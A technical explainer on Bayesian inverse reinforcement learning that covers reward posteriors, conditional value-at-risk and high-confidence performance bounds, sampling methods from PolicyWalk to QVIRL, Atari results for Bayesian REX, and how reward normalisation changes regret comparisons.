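# Conditional value-at-risk and high-confidence bounds over Bayesian reward posteriors

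## Acting on a reward function that is only partly known

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a risk measure from finance, is the average outcome over the worst share of cases, such as the worst 5%. Machine learning researchers apply it to agents that infer what a human wants from demonstrations of a task or judgements about which of two behaviours is better. This evidence almost never identifies the goal with certainty, so a Bayesian method assigns probabilities to many candidate goals. An engineer can then calculate, with a chosen level of confidence, a limit on how badly a given behaviour might turn out (a high-confidence bound), or look for a behaviour that still performs acceptably if one of the less favourable candidates is the true goal.

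*Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) gives the example of a hospital robot that has learned from demonstrations how to lift a patient out of bed. Before using the robot on patients, the hospital would want an upper bound on how far its way of lifting might fall short of the best one, by the demonstrator's standards. If the bound is too high, the robot can ask for more demonstrations.

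### Policies, rewards and feature counts

The usual model of such a task is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function, which assigns a number to how desirable each state or action is. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, possibly at random. A policy's value is the expected total reward from following it. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor of 0.95, each step of delay reduces a reward's weight by 5%.

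Reward functions are hard to write down. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list what a driver trades off: following distance, distance from the curb and from pedestrians, speed, a slight liking for the middle lane, not changing lanes too often. Both could drive competently, and neither believed they could put numbers on these. They assumed instead that the reward is linear, meaning a weighted sum of known features of the state. The value of a policy then splits into two parts:

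**policy value = weights × feature counts, or V = w · μ**

Here w holds one weight per feature, and μ holds the feature counts, the expected (discounted) total of each feature along the policy's path.

In a simplified version of a test case from *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020), a robot has to cross a tiled floor to reach an exit, and each tile it crosses carries a penalty. From one corner, it can take a shortcut over two white tiles and one red one, or a detour over seven white tiles. If the penalty is 1 for a white tile and 2 for a red one, the total reward without discounting is −4 for the shortcut and −7 for the detour. If the penalty for a red tile is 50 instead, the shortcut's total drops to −52 and the detour's stays at −7.

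The feature counts depend only on the policy and the floor, and the weights depend only on the human, so an engineer can compute the counts once and then value the same policy under thousands of different weights with almost no further computation. Brown (2020) points out in *Safe and Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the features can be complicated functions of the state, so the linear form is less restrictive than it looks.

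### Why demonstrations leave the reward open

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from a demonstrator's behaviour. An agent can use that reward function to choose actions in states the demonstrator never visited, where it has no demonstrated actions to copy.

Suppose the demonstrator crosses the floor on white tiles and avoids the red ones, on a stretch where the white route is no longer than the red. Red is evidently worse than white, but the path doesn't show how much worse, because the demonstrator would take it whether red were twice as bad or fifty times as bad. The robot in the far corner has to choose between the shortcut and the long detour, and the right choice depends on how much worse red is.

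Even perfect information about optimal behaviour would not identify the reward, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021). Choi and Kim observe in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011) that infinitely many rewards fit a policy, including constant ones, under which all policies are equally good. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell already treated this degeneracy as a key issue in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000).

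The scale of the reward is also unknown. Multiplying all the weights by ten leaves the best policy unchanged but makes every loss ten times as large, so a bound on the loss is meaningless unless the scale is fixed. Brown and Niekum fix it by requiring the absolute values of the weights to sum to 1. This is a convention rather than something learned about the human, and any method that compares values across reward hypotheses depends on such a convention.

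A reward hypothesis is a reward function that might be what the human wants. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) introduced the Bayesian treatment, which starts from a prior, the probability of each hypothesis before any evidence. The likelihood is the probability of the observed demonstrations if a given hypothesis were true. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling so that the total is 1 gives the reward posterior, the probability of each hypothesis after the evidence.

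Ramachandran and Amir's likelihood assumes that the demonstrator usually picks the better action, with a reliability set by a parameter often written β. If β is 10, as in Brown and colleagues' floor experiment, and the demonstrator chooses between a white step and a red step that is worse by 1, the model gives the white step a probability of 0.99995. If red were worse by 50 instead, that probability could rise by at most 0.00005. The likelihood therefore barely distinguishes "bad" from "terrible", and their relative probability comes almost entirely from the prior. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) lists softening the effect of a small data set as an advantage of priors, but the prior has a much larger influence than that on how bad the red tiles are estimated to be.

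Not knowing the penalty for red is epistemic uncertainty, which one question to the demonstrator could resolve. Aleatoric uncertainty is chance in the environment. If the floor is slippery and one step in ten lands on a neighbouring tile, asking questions won't change that. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021) note in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* that most earlier work on risk-averse agents took the reward as known and dealt with chance in the environment. Here, the risk aversion applies to uncertainty about the reward instead. The policy value already averages over slips, so a policy has a single value under each reward hypothesis, and the spread of those values is purely epistemic. A policy can therefore look safe by this measure and still run a small risk of a disastrous slip.

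### Most probable, average or worst

There are three standard ways to turn a posterior into a policy. We can compare them on the tiles by supposing that the penalty for red is 50 with probability p and 2 otherwise.

An engineer can take the most probable reward (the maximum a posteriori, or MAP, estimate) and plan as if it were true. The robot then takes the shortcut whenever p is below one half, so even a 49% chance of a very bad outcome doesn't affect its choice. Ramachandran and Amir object that reward posteriors typically have several peaks, in which case the highest one represents the whole distribution poorly. In their example, an expert's chosen action leads at random to one of three states. A high reward at any of the three would explain the choice, but the MAP estimate keeps only one of these explanations.

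Following the average reward uses the whole posterior. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the best policy for the average reward also has the smallest expected loss over the posterior, where the loss is the shortfall from the policy that is optimal under each hypothesis. The main step follows from the formula above. A fixed policy has the same feature counts under every hypothesis, so the average of w · μ equals the average w times μ. The weakness is that two posteriors with the same average therefore lead to the same policy, even if one is much wider. On the tiles, the average value of the shortcut is −4 − 48p, which is higher than −7 as long as p is below 6.25%. In Brown and colleagues' experiment, where the costs of both colours were unknown, the policy for the average reward cut through the red tiles.

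Choi and Kim raise a different objection to the average reward. It includes rewards that clash with the demonstrations, and these can shift the average so much that its best policy contradicts what the demonstrator did. Their example is a chain of five states with a reward of 0.1 at the left end and 1 at the right. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4; the other jumps back to the left end. The demonstrator always heads right. Even with a prior centred on the true rewards, the average reward makes the robot in the leftmost state choose the jump, which keeps it there. The most probable reward gives the correct policy in every state.

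In gridworld tests with the correct prior, planning with the most probable reward lost less value than planning with the average reward in all four settings with results for both, though only one gap was large (0.16 against 2.21). With a uniform prior, it lost less in three of four. These results are consistent with the theorem, which concerns the expected loss over the posterior, because a policy that is best on average can still be bad for the one reward function the human has. However, the tests measured average performance, and a method can do well on that while ignoring a small chance of disaster.

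The cautious alternative is maxmin, which chooses the policy whose value under the worst reward is highest. On the tiles, this means taking the detour for any p above zero. Brown and Niekum object that the worst reward may be extremely unlikely given the demonstrations, so the resulting bounds are loose. Some maxmin methods do not use the likelihood at all. One is LPAL, which Umar Syed and colleagues published in 2008 and which Brown and colleagues adapted and ran on their floor. It guards against the weights that would most penalize the robot for departing from the demonstrator's feature counts, whether or not those weights explain the demonstration. The only full protection is to match the counts exactly, so the robot avoided the red tiles but also tried to cross as many white tiles as the demonstrator had. It moved partly at random and did not always reach the exit quickly, which is not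 a goal anyone would infer from the demonstration.

### Looking at the lower tail

One compromise between the average and the worst case is to rank the hypotheses by how well the policy does under them and consider only the lowest-ranked ones. The confidence level α sets how much of the probability to include, so α = 0.95 means the worst 5%. CVaR is the average policy value in that tail, and value-at-risk (VaR) is the value at its upper edge.

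For the shortcut, as long as p is below 5%, the tail consists of all the hypotheses in which red costs 50, topped up with ones in which it costs 2. Its average is −4 − 960p. The detour is worth −7 throughout. The four rules therefore switch to the detour at very different points:

| Rule | Robot takes the detour once the chance that red costs 50 exceeds |
|---|---|
| Most probable reward | 50% |
| Average reward | 6.25% |
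| Average over the worst 5% | about 0.3% |
| Worst reward (maxmin) | 0 |

With the tail rule, a remote possibility still counts, but in proportion to its probability. The right amount of caution depends on the job. In an example from Brown and colleagues, a car should slow down or change lanes when it meets an unfamiliar object on the road, but a vacuum cleaner can probably carry on when it meets an unfamiliar pattern on the floor. Their method therefore lets the user mix the tail average with the ordinary average.

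A tail-sensitive robot may still cross red tiles, depending on its objective as well as its level of caution. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 reward hypotheses from the posterior for their floor and set α to 0.95. When the robot maximised the tail average of its own policy value, it crossed one red tile at the far right, because white tiles might also be heavily penalised and a long detour over them could score very badly. When the objective was its margin over the demonstrator, it avoided red completely, because the demonstrator had never stepped on it.

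Both versions did better across the posterior than LPAL and than maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which ignores risk. This is modest evidence, because the floor was designed to show the method's strengths and the policies were scored on the same posterior they were optimised against, with no true reward to check them by. The paper warns that the method does not guarantee safety.

### How the methods developed

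Planning for a percentile predates its use on learned rewards. Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, studied decision processes with uncertain rewards and transitions, and looked for policies that do well with a chosen probability. They had presented a first version in 2007, in *Percentile Optimization in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Application to Efficient Exploration*. Some forms of the problem can be solved efficiently, but others are highly intractable. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) treats the criterion as aversion to epistemic uncertainty, as does the later work on learned rewards.

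Brown and Niekum introduced percentiles to inverse reinforcement learning in a 2018 AAAI paper, which gave the first practical high-confidence bounds on how much a policy loses when the agent has only demonstrations to learn from. Their method needed far fewer demonstrations than earlier bounds, but it took a great deal of computation because the agent had to solve a planning problem for every reward hypothesis it tried.

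In 2020, Bayesian REX (Bayesian Reward Extrapolation), which Brown describes in the dissertation, made posteriors practical for tasks as large as Atari games played from the screen. It learns from ranked demonstrations and avoids the repeated planning. BROIL, the method that Brown and colleagues tested on the tiled floor, also appeared in 2020. It finds a policy, rather than only bounding one, by directly optimising the mix of average and CVaR, but it requires known dynamics and a finite list of states and actions. In 2021, Javed and colleagues removed both requirements with PG-BROIL, which improves a policy step by step from trial runs and so also works with continuous states and actions.

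## Step one: drawing reward functions that fit the evidence

The later steps all start from a long list of reward hypotheses, in which more probable ones appear more often. An engineer can find the worst 5% of cases for a policy by sorting the list by how well the policy does under each hypothesis and counting from the bottom. Outside a few special cases, nobody can write the posterior as a formula, so the list has to be made by drawing samples. For more than a decade after 2007, sampling was so slow that the method was limited to small problems, such as grids of tiles and simple driving simulators.

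### Scoring a reward function against a demonstration

Sampling requires a number for how well a reward hypothesis explains what the demonstrator did. Ramachandran and Amir built theirs from Q-values. The Q-value of an action, Q(s, a), is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. They assumed that the demonstrator picks actions with these probabilities:

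**P(a | s) = exp(β · Q(s, a)) ÷ (sum of exp(β · Q(s, b)) over all available actions b)**

This is the softmax, or Boltzmann, model. Multiplying the probabilities of all the recorded steps gives the likelihood of the whole demonstration. This is valid only if the demonstrator sticks to one policy and isn't still learning or exploring, which Ramachandran and Amir assume. This assumption also allows gaps in the record, and Brown and Niekum point out that even disconnected state-action pairs can be used.

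If the reliability parameter β is zero, the demonstrator acts at random, and as β grows, the demonstrator becomes nearly certain to choose the best action. The probabilities depend on β times the gap in Q-values. If there are two actions and one has a Q-value higher by 1, the demonstrator picks it 73% of the time when β is 1 and 88% of the time when β is 2.

Only the product of β and the reward matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β. A value of β is therefore meaningful only once the scale of the rewards is fixed, and values from different papers are not comparable. Ramachandran and Amir call this parameter α, which here stands for the confidence level, and Brown and Niekum call it c. The engineer usually chooses β in advance, and a bad choice distorts the posterior.

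The engineer also chooses the prior. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a flat one for someone with no opinion, and a bell-shaped or sharply peaked one when most states probably have rewards near zero. For planning problems with a few goal states, they suggest a prior with peaks at both ends of the range. They also tested adventure games in which an agent searches a dungeon for treasure, using a prior from the physics of magnets that makes similar situations likely to have similar rewards. For instance, once the agent has the treasure, it no longer matters whether the door is locked. Ng and Russell's algorithm from 2000 is a special case of the Bayesian one. Given a complete and optimal policy, it returns the most probable reward under a sharply peaked (Laplacian) prior.

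### Walking through the space of rewards

The constant that rescales the posterior to a total of 1 is out of reach, because computing it would mean adding up over every possible reward function. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) sampling gets around this by using only ratios:

1. Start from some reward function, for instance a random one.
2. Propose a small random change to it.
3. Compute prior times likelihood for the proposal, and divide by the same product for the current reward function. The unknown constant cancels.
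4. If the ratio is above 1, move to the proposal. If it is below 1, move with a probability equal to the ratio, and otherwise stay.
5. Write down the current reward function and return to step 2.

After enough rounds, the share of entries in any region of reward space approaches that region's posterior probability. Practitioners discard the early entries, which still depend on the starting point, and often keep only every fifth or twentieth of the rest because neighbouring entries are nearly identical.

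Computing the likelihood in step 3 takes the most time. A Q-value depends on what an optimal agent would do next, which depends on the rewards everywhere else. On the tiled floor, the value of stepping onto a white tile includes the rewards along the whole remaining route to the exit. If a proposal lowers the penalty for red tiles near the exit, the best route may change, which may change the Q-value of a step at the other end of the floor. The sampler therefore has to solve the entire decision problem again for each proposal, including the ones it rejects. Storing a policy's feature counts does not avoid this, because the optimal policy changes with the reward.

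PolicyWalk, Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, reduces computation by storing the optimal policy for the current reward. If that policy is still optimal for the proposed reward, the sampler gets the Q-values by solving linear equations. Otherwise, it starts planning from the old policy, which usually needs only a few changes.

Ramachandran and Amir also proved that with a flat prior, the chain gets close to the posterior in a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of states. Their proof requires the rewards to shrink as the number of states grows. They consider this harmless because multiplying the average reward by a constant afterwards doesn't change the best policy. That argument works for the average but not for the tail. With β fixed, tiny rewards make any demonstrator look almost random. Under the proof's conditions, the likelihoods of the best and worst hypotheses differ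 by at most a fixed factor, however many states there are, so the evidence can move the posterior only a limited distance from the prior, and sampling is easy.

In *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) timed PolicyWalk on small grids. Each effective sample, meaning a stretch of the chain equivalent to one independent draw, took 0.86 seconds on a grid of 9 tiles, 9 seconds on 36 tiles and 246 seconds on 144 tiles. At that rate, a thousand effective samples on the largest grid would take almost three days.

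For a video game, solving the decision problem means training an agent from scratch. In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) estimate that this takes more than ten hours per sample on a graphics processor. At that rate, a chain of 100,000 samples would take over a century.

### Ranking whole runs instead of judging actions

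The same paper presents Bayesian REX, which avoids the problem by using a different kind of evidence. Someone ranks recorded runs of the task (trajectories) from worse to better, and a reward hypothesis scores well if it puts the runs in the same order. The formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952:

**P(run A ranks above run B) = exp(β · R(A)) ÷ (exp(β · R(A)) + exp(β · R(B)))**

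R(A) is the total reward that the hypothesis assigns to the states in run A, and β now represents trust in the ranking. Multiplying the probabilities for all the ranked pairs gives the likelihood. The likelihood doesn't depend on optimal behaviour, so the sampler only has to add up rewards along existing recordings, without a planner or access to the environment. The rankings don't have to cover every pair or come from a person. A program can save runs while an agent is learning and rank later ones higher, or add noise to a demonstration and rank the noisier versions lower.

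The tiled floor gives an example small enough to work by hand. Suppose a person ranks the detour (seven white tiles) above the shortcut (two white tiles and one red). Let β be 1, and compare two weight vectors whose absolute values sum to 1:

| Weights (white, red) | Total for detour | Total for shortcut | Probability of this ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5, −0.5 | −3.5 | −1.5 | 1 ÷ (1 + e²) = 0.119 |
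| −0.1, −0.9 | −0.7 | −1.1 | 1 ÷ (1 + e^−0.4) = 0.599 |

The likelihood ratio is 0.599 ÷ 0.119, or about 5. With a flat prior, the sampler always accepts a move from the first vector to the second, and accepts the reverse move one time in five. If β were 10, the ratio would be about 480 million and the sampler would practically never move back.

The demonstrations in the previous section left open how much worse red is than white. This ranking is evidence that red is more than five times as bad, since otherwise the detour would not be better. But the likelihood ratio between "ten times as bad" and "fifty times as bad" is only 1.16, so the choice between those two still depends almost entirely on the prior. Ranking a detour of 32 white tiles above the shortcut would raise that ratio to 4.3. Rankings are therefore most informative when the two runs trade off the features whose relative weight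 is in doubt.

### From screen images to 64 features

In an Atari game the agent sees four consecutive greyscale frames of 84 by 84 pixels, 28,224 numbers in all. Writing features for this by hand is hopeless, so Brown and colleagues trained a neural network to compress the frames into 64 numbers (an embedding). They used only the twelve ranked demonstrations and gave the network several exercises at once:

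- from the embeddings of two consecutive moments, predict which action the player took between them;
- from an embedding and an action, predict what comes next;
- from two moments in the same run, predict how far apart in time they are;
- reconstruct the original frames from the embedding;
- predict which of two runs ranks higher.

All but the last of these exercises are self-supervised, meaning the correct answers come from the recordings themselves. Brown and colleagues worried that a network trained only on a few rankings would rely on accidental differences between the runs. Predicting actions makes the embedding more likely to encode the player's movements, and predicting elapsed time makes it more likely to encode long-term progress. Every exercise except the reconstruction uses a single layer to compute its output from the embedding, which encourages the network to store information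 in a form that a weighted sum can use.

They then froze everything except the last layer. The reward of a state becomes w · φ(s), where φ(s) holds the 64 features and w holds 64 weights, and the sampler changes only w. This has a large effect on the cost. The total reward of a run is w · Φ, where Φ is the sum of the features over all its frames. Since Φ no longer changes, the program computes it once per demonstration and stores it. For m demonstrations of T frames each, N samples, k features and a network that needs |R| operations per frame, the cost falls as follows:

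**before: m × T × N × |R|**

**after: m × T × |R| + m × k × N**

With twelve demonstrations of, say, 1,000 frames each, drawing 100,000 samples would take 1.2 billion passes through the network using the first formula. Using the second, it would take 12,000 passes and about 77 million ordinary multiplications. As with hand-written features, we can then use one estimate of a policy's feature counts to calculate its value under every sampled reward. Brown and colleagues made this estimate from 100 games. Step three uses the resulting list of values to calculate the bounds.

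Drawing 100,000 reward samples using the 66 comparisons among twelve runs took about five minutes on a laptop, without using its graphics processor. A single sample takes ten hours or more when an agent has to be trained at every step of the chain. The five minutes don't include pre-training, which ran on a graphics processor, or training an agent on one of the sampled or averaged rewards, which is still necessary to get a policy. That training took 50 million frames in these experiments, but it happens only once, after the sampling.

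The figure of 100,000 also counts every entry in the chain, and consecutive entries differ only slightly. For the Atari experiments, Brown and colleagues ran 200,000 steps, dropped the first 5,000 and kept every twentieth, which leaves 9,750. The worst 5% of these contains fewer than 500 reward functions. They also excluded in advance any weights that gave the lowest-ranked demonstration a negative total reward, because they wanted rewards that a learning algorithm could use. That exclusion changes the pessimistic end of the posterior, which a tail measure depends on.

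### Scores on five Atari games

The demonstrations were deliberately poor. They came from agents early in training, and the best Breakout run scored 32. Brown and colleagues hid the on-screen score from the learner, sampled reward functions from the posterior, and trained one agent on their average and another on the most probable one. They compared these agents with two methods that produce no posterior, T-REX and GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning). T-REX uses the same runs and rankings to find a single best-fitting reward function. GAIL trains an agent until its behaviour is hard to tell apart from the demonstrations. It cannot use rankings, so Brown and colleagues gave it ten runs about as good as the best of the twelve demonstrations.

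| Game | Best demonstration | Bayesian REX, average reward | Bayesian REX, most probable reward | T-REX | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,505 | 5,870 | 3,336 | 356 |
| Breakout | 32 | 391 | 393 | 221 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 488 | 135 | 587 | 0.3 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 735 | 606 | 747 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,119 | 961 | 1,033 | 370 |

Bayesian REX beat the best demonstration in all five games. An agent can outperform its demonstrations because a reward function that ranks a demonstration scoring 30 above one scoring 10 may also assign higher reward to play that nobody demonstrated. GAIL is trained to imitate the demonstrations, so its low scores have little to do with Bayesian inference.

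T-REX is the more useful comparison. Bayesian REX scored higher in three games and lower in two, and its lead in Space Invaders is about one standard error. The two methods also differ in their features and in how they pass rewards to the learning algorithm, so the gains in Beam Rider and Breakout may not come from the posterior at all. These results suggest that keeping thousands of hypotheses did not reduce performance much. The rankings came from the true game scores, so they had none of the mistakes that human rankings would contain.

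In Enduro, a racing game, the agent trained on the most probable reward scored 135 and the one trained on the average reward scored 488. An earlier version of the work had the opposite result. In *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, Brown and Niekum (2019) pre-trained the features on rankings alone, and the most probable reward did better in four of the five games, including Enduro (570 against 450). These experiments don't settle whether the most probable or the average reward summarizes a posterior better.

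The choice of pre-training exercises had large and uneven effects. With only the self-supervised exercises, the agents scored zero in Enduro and less than 200 in Beam Rider. With only the ranking exercise, they scored roughly 1,400 to 1,480 in Space Invaders, which was better than with the full set. Using all the exercises together gave the most even results.

### When demonstrations are better evidence than rankings

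The older method is practical to run on small grids, so Brown and colleagues could compare the two kinds of evidence directly. They generated 100 random 6-by-6 grids with four features, sampled a posterior by each method, and planned for the average of the sampled reward functions. The numbers below are the average loss compared with the optimal policy under the true reward.

| Evidence | Method | 2 runs | 5 runs | 10 runs | 30 runs |
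|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal demonstrations | Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning | 0.045 | 0.034 | 0.018 | 0.006 |
| Optimal demonstrations, ranked above random runs | Bayesian REX | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.040 | 0.034 |
| Random runs, ranked by true reward | Bayesian REX | 1.796 | 0.393 | 0.026 | 0.006 |
| Random runs, treated as demonstrations | Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning | 3.512 | 3.319 | 2.791 | 3.158 |

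Even a few optimal demonstrations provide a lot of information, because each contains up to 20 steps and the likelihood compares the chosen action with all the alternatives at every step. Two ranked runs provide only one comparison, but ten provide 45 and thirty provide 435. From about ten runs onwards, rankings of completely random behaviour were as good as optimal demonstrations.

The result in the last row arises because Brown and colleagues set β to 50, which makes the sampler treat random moves as those of a near-perfect expert, and more data of that kind doesn't help. They also tried a variant of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning that accepts runs labelled good or bad. With 20 ranked runs, its best loss was 0.843, against 0.006 for Bayesian REX.

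They advise using the classical method if a few near-optimal demonstrations and a fast planner are available, and rankings otherwise. The test scored only the policy for the average reward, so it did not measure whether either posterior had the right width, and a posterior with an accurate centre can still have a badly wrong tail.

### Other sources of reward hypotheses

A posterior can also start from a reward function that a designer has written down, instead of demonstrations or rankings. Inverse reward design, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, treats that function as evidence of what the designer wanted, reliable mainly in the situations the designer had in mind. Brown and colleagues note that, like the classical method, it has to solve a planning problem for each reward hypothesis.

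An ensemble can stand in for the full posterior and takes less computation. An engineer trains several reward networks from different random starting points, often on different portions of the data, and treats each as one reward hypothesis. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) does this for rewards on partial chains of reasoning, using a weighted sum over the networks in place of the full posterior. A small ensemble represents tails poorly, since the lowest of five networks already stands for a fifth of the probability. When Brown and colleagues tested an ensemble of five, they pooled each network's predicted scores for 100 separate games. This gives more numbers to sort, but it mixes luck within a game with uncertainty about the reward.

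They also tried dropout, which randomly switches off parts of one network to imitate a large ensemble. Critics object that the resulting spread doesn't shrink as data accumulate, as uncertainty about the reward should. Agents trained with either substitute performed erratically across games. Both substitutes led to scores of zero in Seaquest, but dropout had the highest score of all in Beam Rider, at 7,243.

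### Sampling values instead of rewards

PolicyWalk and Bayesian REX are now part of the field's history, and later work has removed the planning bottleneck without requiring rankings. The key is an equation that links rewards and Q-values:

**R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × (expected Q-value of the best action in the next state)**

Here γ is the discount factor. Planning solves this equation for Q given R, which takes many rounds because Q appears twice, but solving for R given Q takes one subtraction. ValueWalk, introduced by Bajgar and colleagues in 2024, therefore proposes Q-values and derives the rewards from them. It needed 0.77 seconds per effective sample on the grid of 144 tiles, so a thousand would take 13 minutes instead of almost three days. On a grid of nine tiles, its samples were statistically indistinguishable from PolicyWalk's.

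The nine-tile grid also shows how a full posterior captures relationships between rewards. The demonstrator walked around a tile with a reward of −30 to reach an exit with a reward of 10. The sampled rewards for the exit were sometimes positive and sometimes mildly negative, because someone who heads for an exit may want what is there or may only want to escape negative rewards elsewhere. The exit's reward was negative only in samples where other rewards were negative too. Separate error bars for each tile would lose this relationship, which affects the value of a route.

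ValueWalk is still slow on larger tasks, such as balancing a pole or landing a simulated spacecraft, which took 2 to 19 hours of computing. A variational method is much faster because it doesn't sample. It assumes that the posterior has a convenient shape, typically a bell curve for each reward, and adjusts the centre and width to fit. AVRIL, which Alex Chan and Mihaela van der Schaar published in 2021, handled the same tasks in one to five minutes. But it keeps a single estimate of the Q-values and ties the rewards to it, which makes the posterior too narrow. On the nine-tile grid, AVRIL gave extremely low probability to the true rewards of both the exit and the dangerous tile. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports trying AVRIL to decide which demonstrations to request next, finding its uncertainty estimates unreliable, and using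 PolicyWalk and ValueWalk instead.

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, August 2026) combined the two ideas in a method called QVIRL. A neural network takes a state and an action and produces a mean and a standard deviation for the Q-value, along with a short vector. QVIRL correlates the Q-values of two actions more strongly when their vectors are more alike. The correlations matter because adding the same amount to every Q-value in a state leaves the likelihood unchanged. The data can therefore tightly constrain the difference between two actions' Q-values while leaving both values very uncertain.

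QVIRL then computes rewards by the same subtraction as ValueWalk, but the maximum of several normally distributed quantities is not itself normally distributed. QVIRL therefore uses a 1961 approximation that takes the maximum of two quantities at a time and replaces each result with a normal distribution of the same mean and variance. Training adjusts the network to make the demonstrated actions probable while keeping the implied rewards close to the prior.

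Bajgar and colleagues call QVIRL the first Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning method to train on raw pixels. Bayesian REX also used screen images in 2020, but it learned from rankings and froze its features before inference. QVIRL learns its features and posterior together, from demonstrations alone. Given 20 games by a near-optimal player, it scored 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders. IQ-Learn, a strong imitation method without a posterior over rewards, scored 20.0 and 740, and AVRIL scored −5.2 in Pong.

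The test of QVIRL's accuracy used 100 random grids of 64 tiles, with ValueWalk's samples as the reference, because no correct posterior is available for an Atari game. A 90% interval should contain the true reward 90% of the time. QVIRL's intervals contained it in 90.1% of the states, ValueWalk's in 88.8% and AVRIL's in 52.1%. All three methods received the β used to generate the demonstrations.

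Bajgar and colleagues also ran a harder test, on the tail of the posterior. They planned one policy for the average reward and another for the average over the worst 10% of reward hypotheses (α = 0.9), and judged both on ValueWalk's samples. On their scale, a random policy scores 0 and the optimal policy for the true reward scores 100. With QVIRL's posterior, planning for the tail raised the tail average only from 49.0 to 49.7 and lowered the overall average from 106 to 90. With ValueWalk's samples, the tail average rose from 59.9 to 62.1, and the overall average fell only from 112 to 108. Even that gain is no larger than the standard errors. Bajgar and colleagues suspect that QVIRL reproduces the tail of the posterior less faithfully than its centre. Accurate intervals for individual tiles don't rule this out, because the total for a route also depends on which rewards are low at the same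 time.

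## Step two: choosing what to measure and how to weigh its worst cases

An engineer who has a list of sampled reward hypotheses and a policy's feature counts can compute one number per hypothesis. The engineer must choose what that number measures, such as the policy's value or its shortfall from another policy, and how to combine the numbers into a single score that reflects the bad cases. Either choice can change which of two policies looks safer.

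### Zero points and scales

Suppose a cleaning robot has two equally probable reward hypotheses: its owner mainly wants speed, or mainly wants thoroughness. Policy A is worth 10 if the owner wants speed and 0 if the owner wants thoroughness. Policy B is worth 8 and 1, respectively. B has the better worst case, 1 compared with A's 0.

If the task never ends and the discount factor is 0.95, adding a reward of −1 at every time step to the speed hypothesis, whatever the robot does, lowers every policy's value under that hypothesis by 20. The changed hypothesis still describes the same owner, who ranks all policies in the same order and by the same margins. But A is now worth −10 and 0, and B is worth −12 and 1, so A has the better worst case. Demonstrations can't show which version is right, because the softmax likelihood depends only on differences between Q-values.

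Regret removes this dependence on the zero point. The usual version compares the policy with the best possible policy under each hypothesis, and most papers call it the expected value difference:

**regret to the optimum = (value of the optimal policy under R) − (value of this policy under R)**

If A and B are the only options, A has a regret of 0 under speed and 1 under thoroughness, while B has a regret of 2 under speed and 0 under thoroughness. Subtracting 20 doesn't change these numbers, because the constant cancels. But regret still depends on scale. Multiplying every reward under the thoroughness hypothesis by 5 doesn't change the owner's preferences, but it raises A's regret under that hypothesis to 5.

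| Quantity | A: speed, thoroughness | B: speed, thoroughness | Better worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 10, 0 | 8, 1 | B |
| Value, with 20 subtracted under speed | −10, 0 | −12, 1 | A |
| Regret to the optimum | 0, 1 | 2, 0 | A |
| Regret, with thoroughness multiplied by 5 | 0, 5 | 2, 0 | B |

Ordinary averages have the same problem with scale. A's average is 5 and B's is 4.5, but the multiplication by 5 raises B's to 6.5 and leaves A's at 5. Changing the zero point doesn't affect the comparison, because it shifts both averages equally.

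The usual remedy is to give every weight vector the same length, but length can be measured in different ways. Brown and Niekum's rule that the absolute values sum to 1 uses the L1 norm. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2024) uses the L2 norm, which makes the squares of the weights sum to 1. Suppose the speed hypothesis puts all its weight on one feature and the thoroughness hypothesis spreads its weight equally over nine. Each of the nine gets a weight of 1/9 under L1 and 1/3 under L2. Switching from L1 to L2 triples every value under thoroughness and changes nothing under speed. A's worst regret rises from 1 to 3 while B's stays at 2, so the choice switches from A to B.

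The evidence doesn't favour either norm. Using a unit norm assumes that all the candidate owners care equally strongly, and the choice of norm determines what "equally" means. Javed and colleagues describe their weights as having unit L2 norm in one experiment and unit L1 norm in an appendix on the method, which suggests that the choice usually gets little attention.

Rewards with unit norm can also express the same preferences at different scales. On a floor with only white and red tiles and no exit, the robot keeps moving forever, so only the gap between the two colours' weights matters. Weights for white and red of −0.1 and −0.9, −0.45 and −0.55, or 0.5 and −0.5 all have an L1 norm of 1 and rank every policy identically. But their gaps are 0.8, 0.1 and 1 respectively, so the regret from stepping on red varies tenfold among these hypotheses.

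### Regret as a percentage

Trinh and colleagues wanted a person to be able to tell a robot how much regret is acceptable, and a limit in raw reward units means nothing to a user if the units are arbitrary. They therefore divide regret by the regret of a policy that moves at random:

**normalised regret = (V_optimal − V_policy) ÷ (V_optimal − V_random)**

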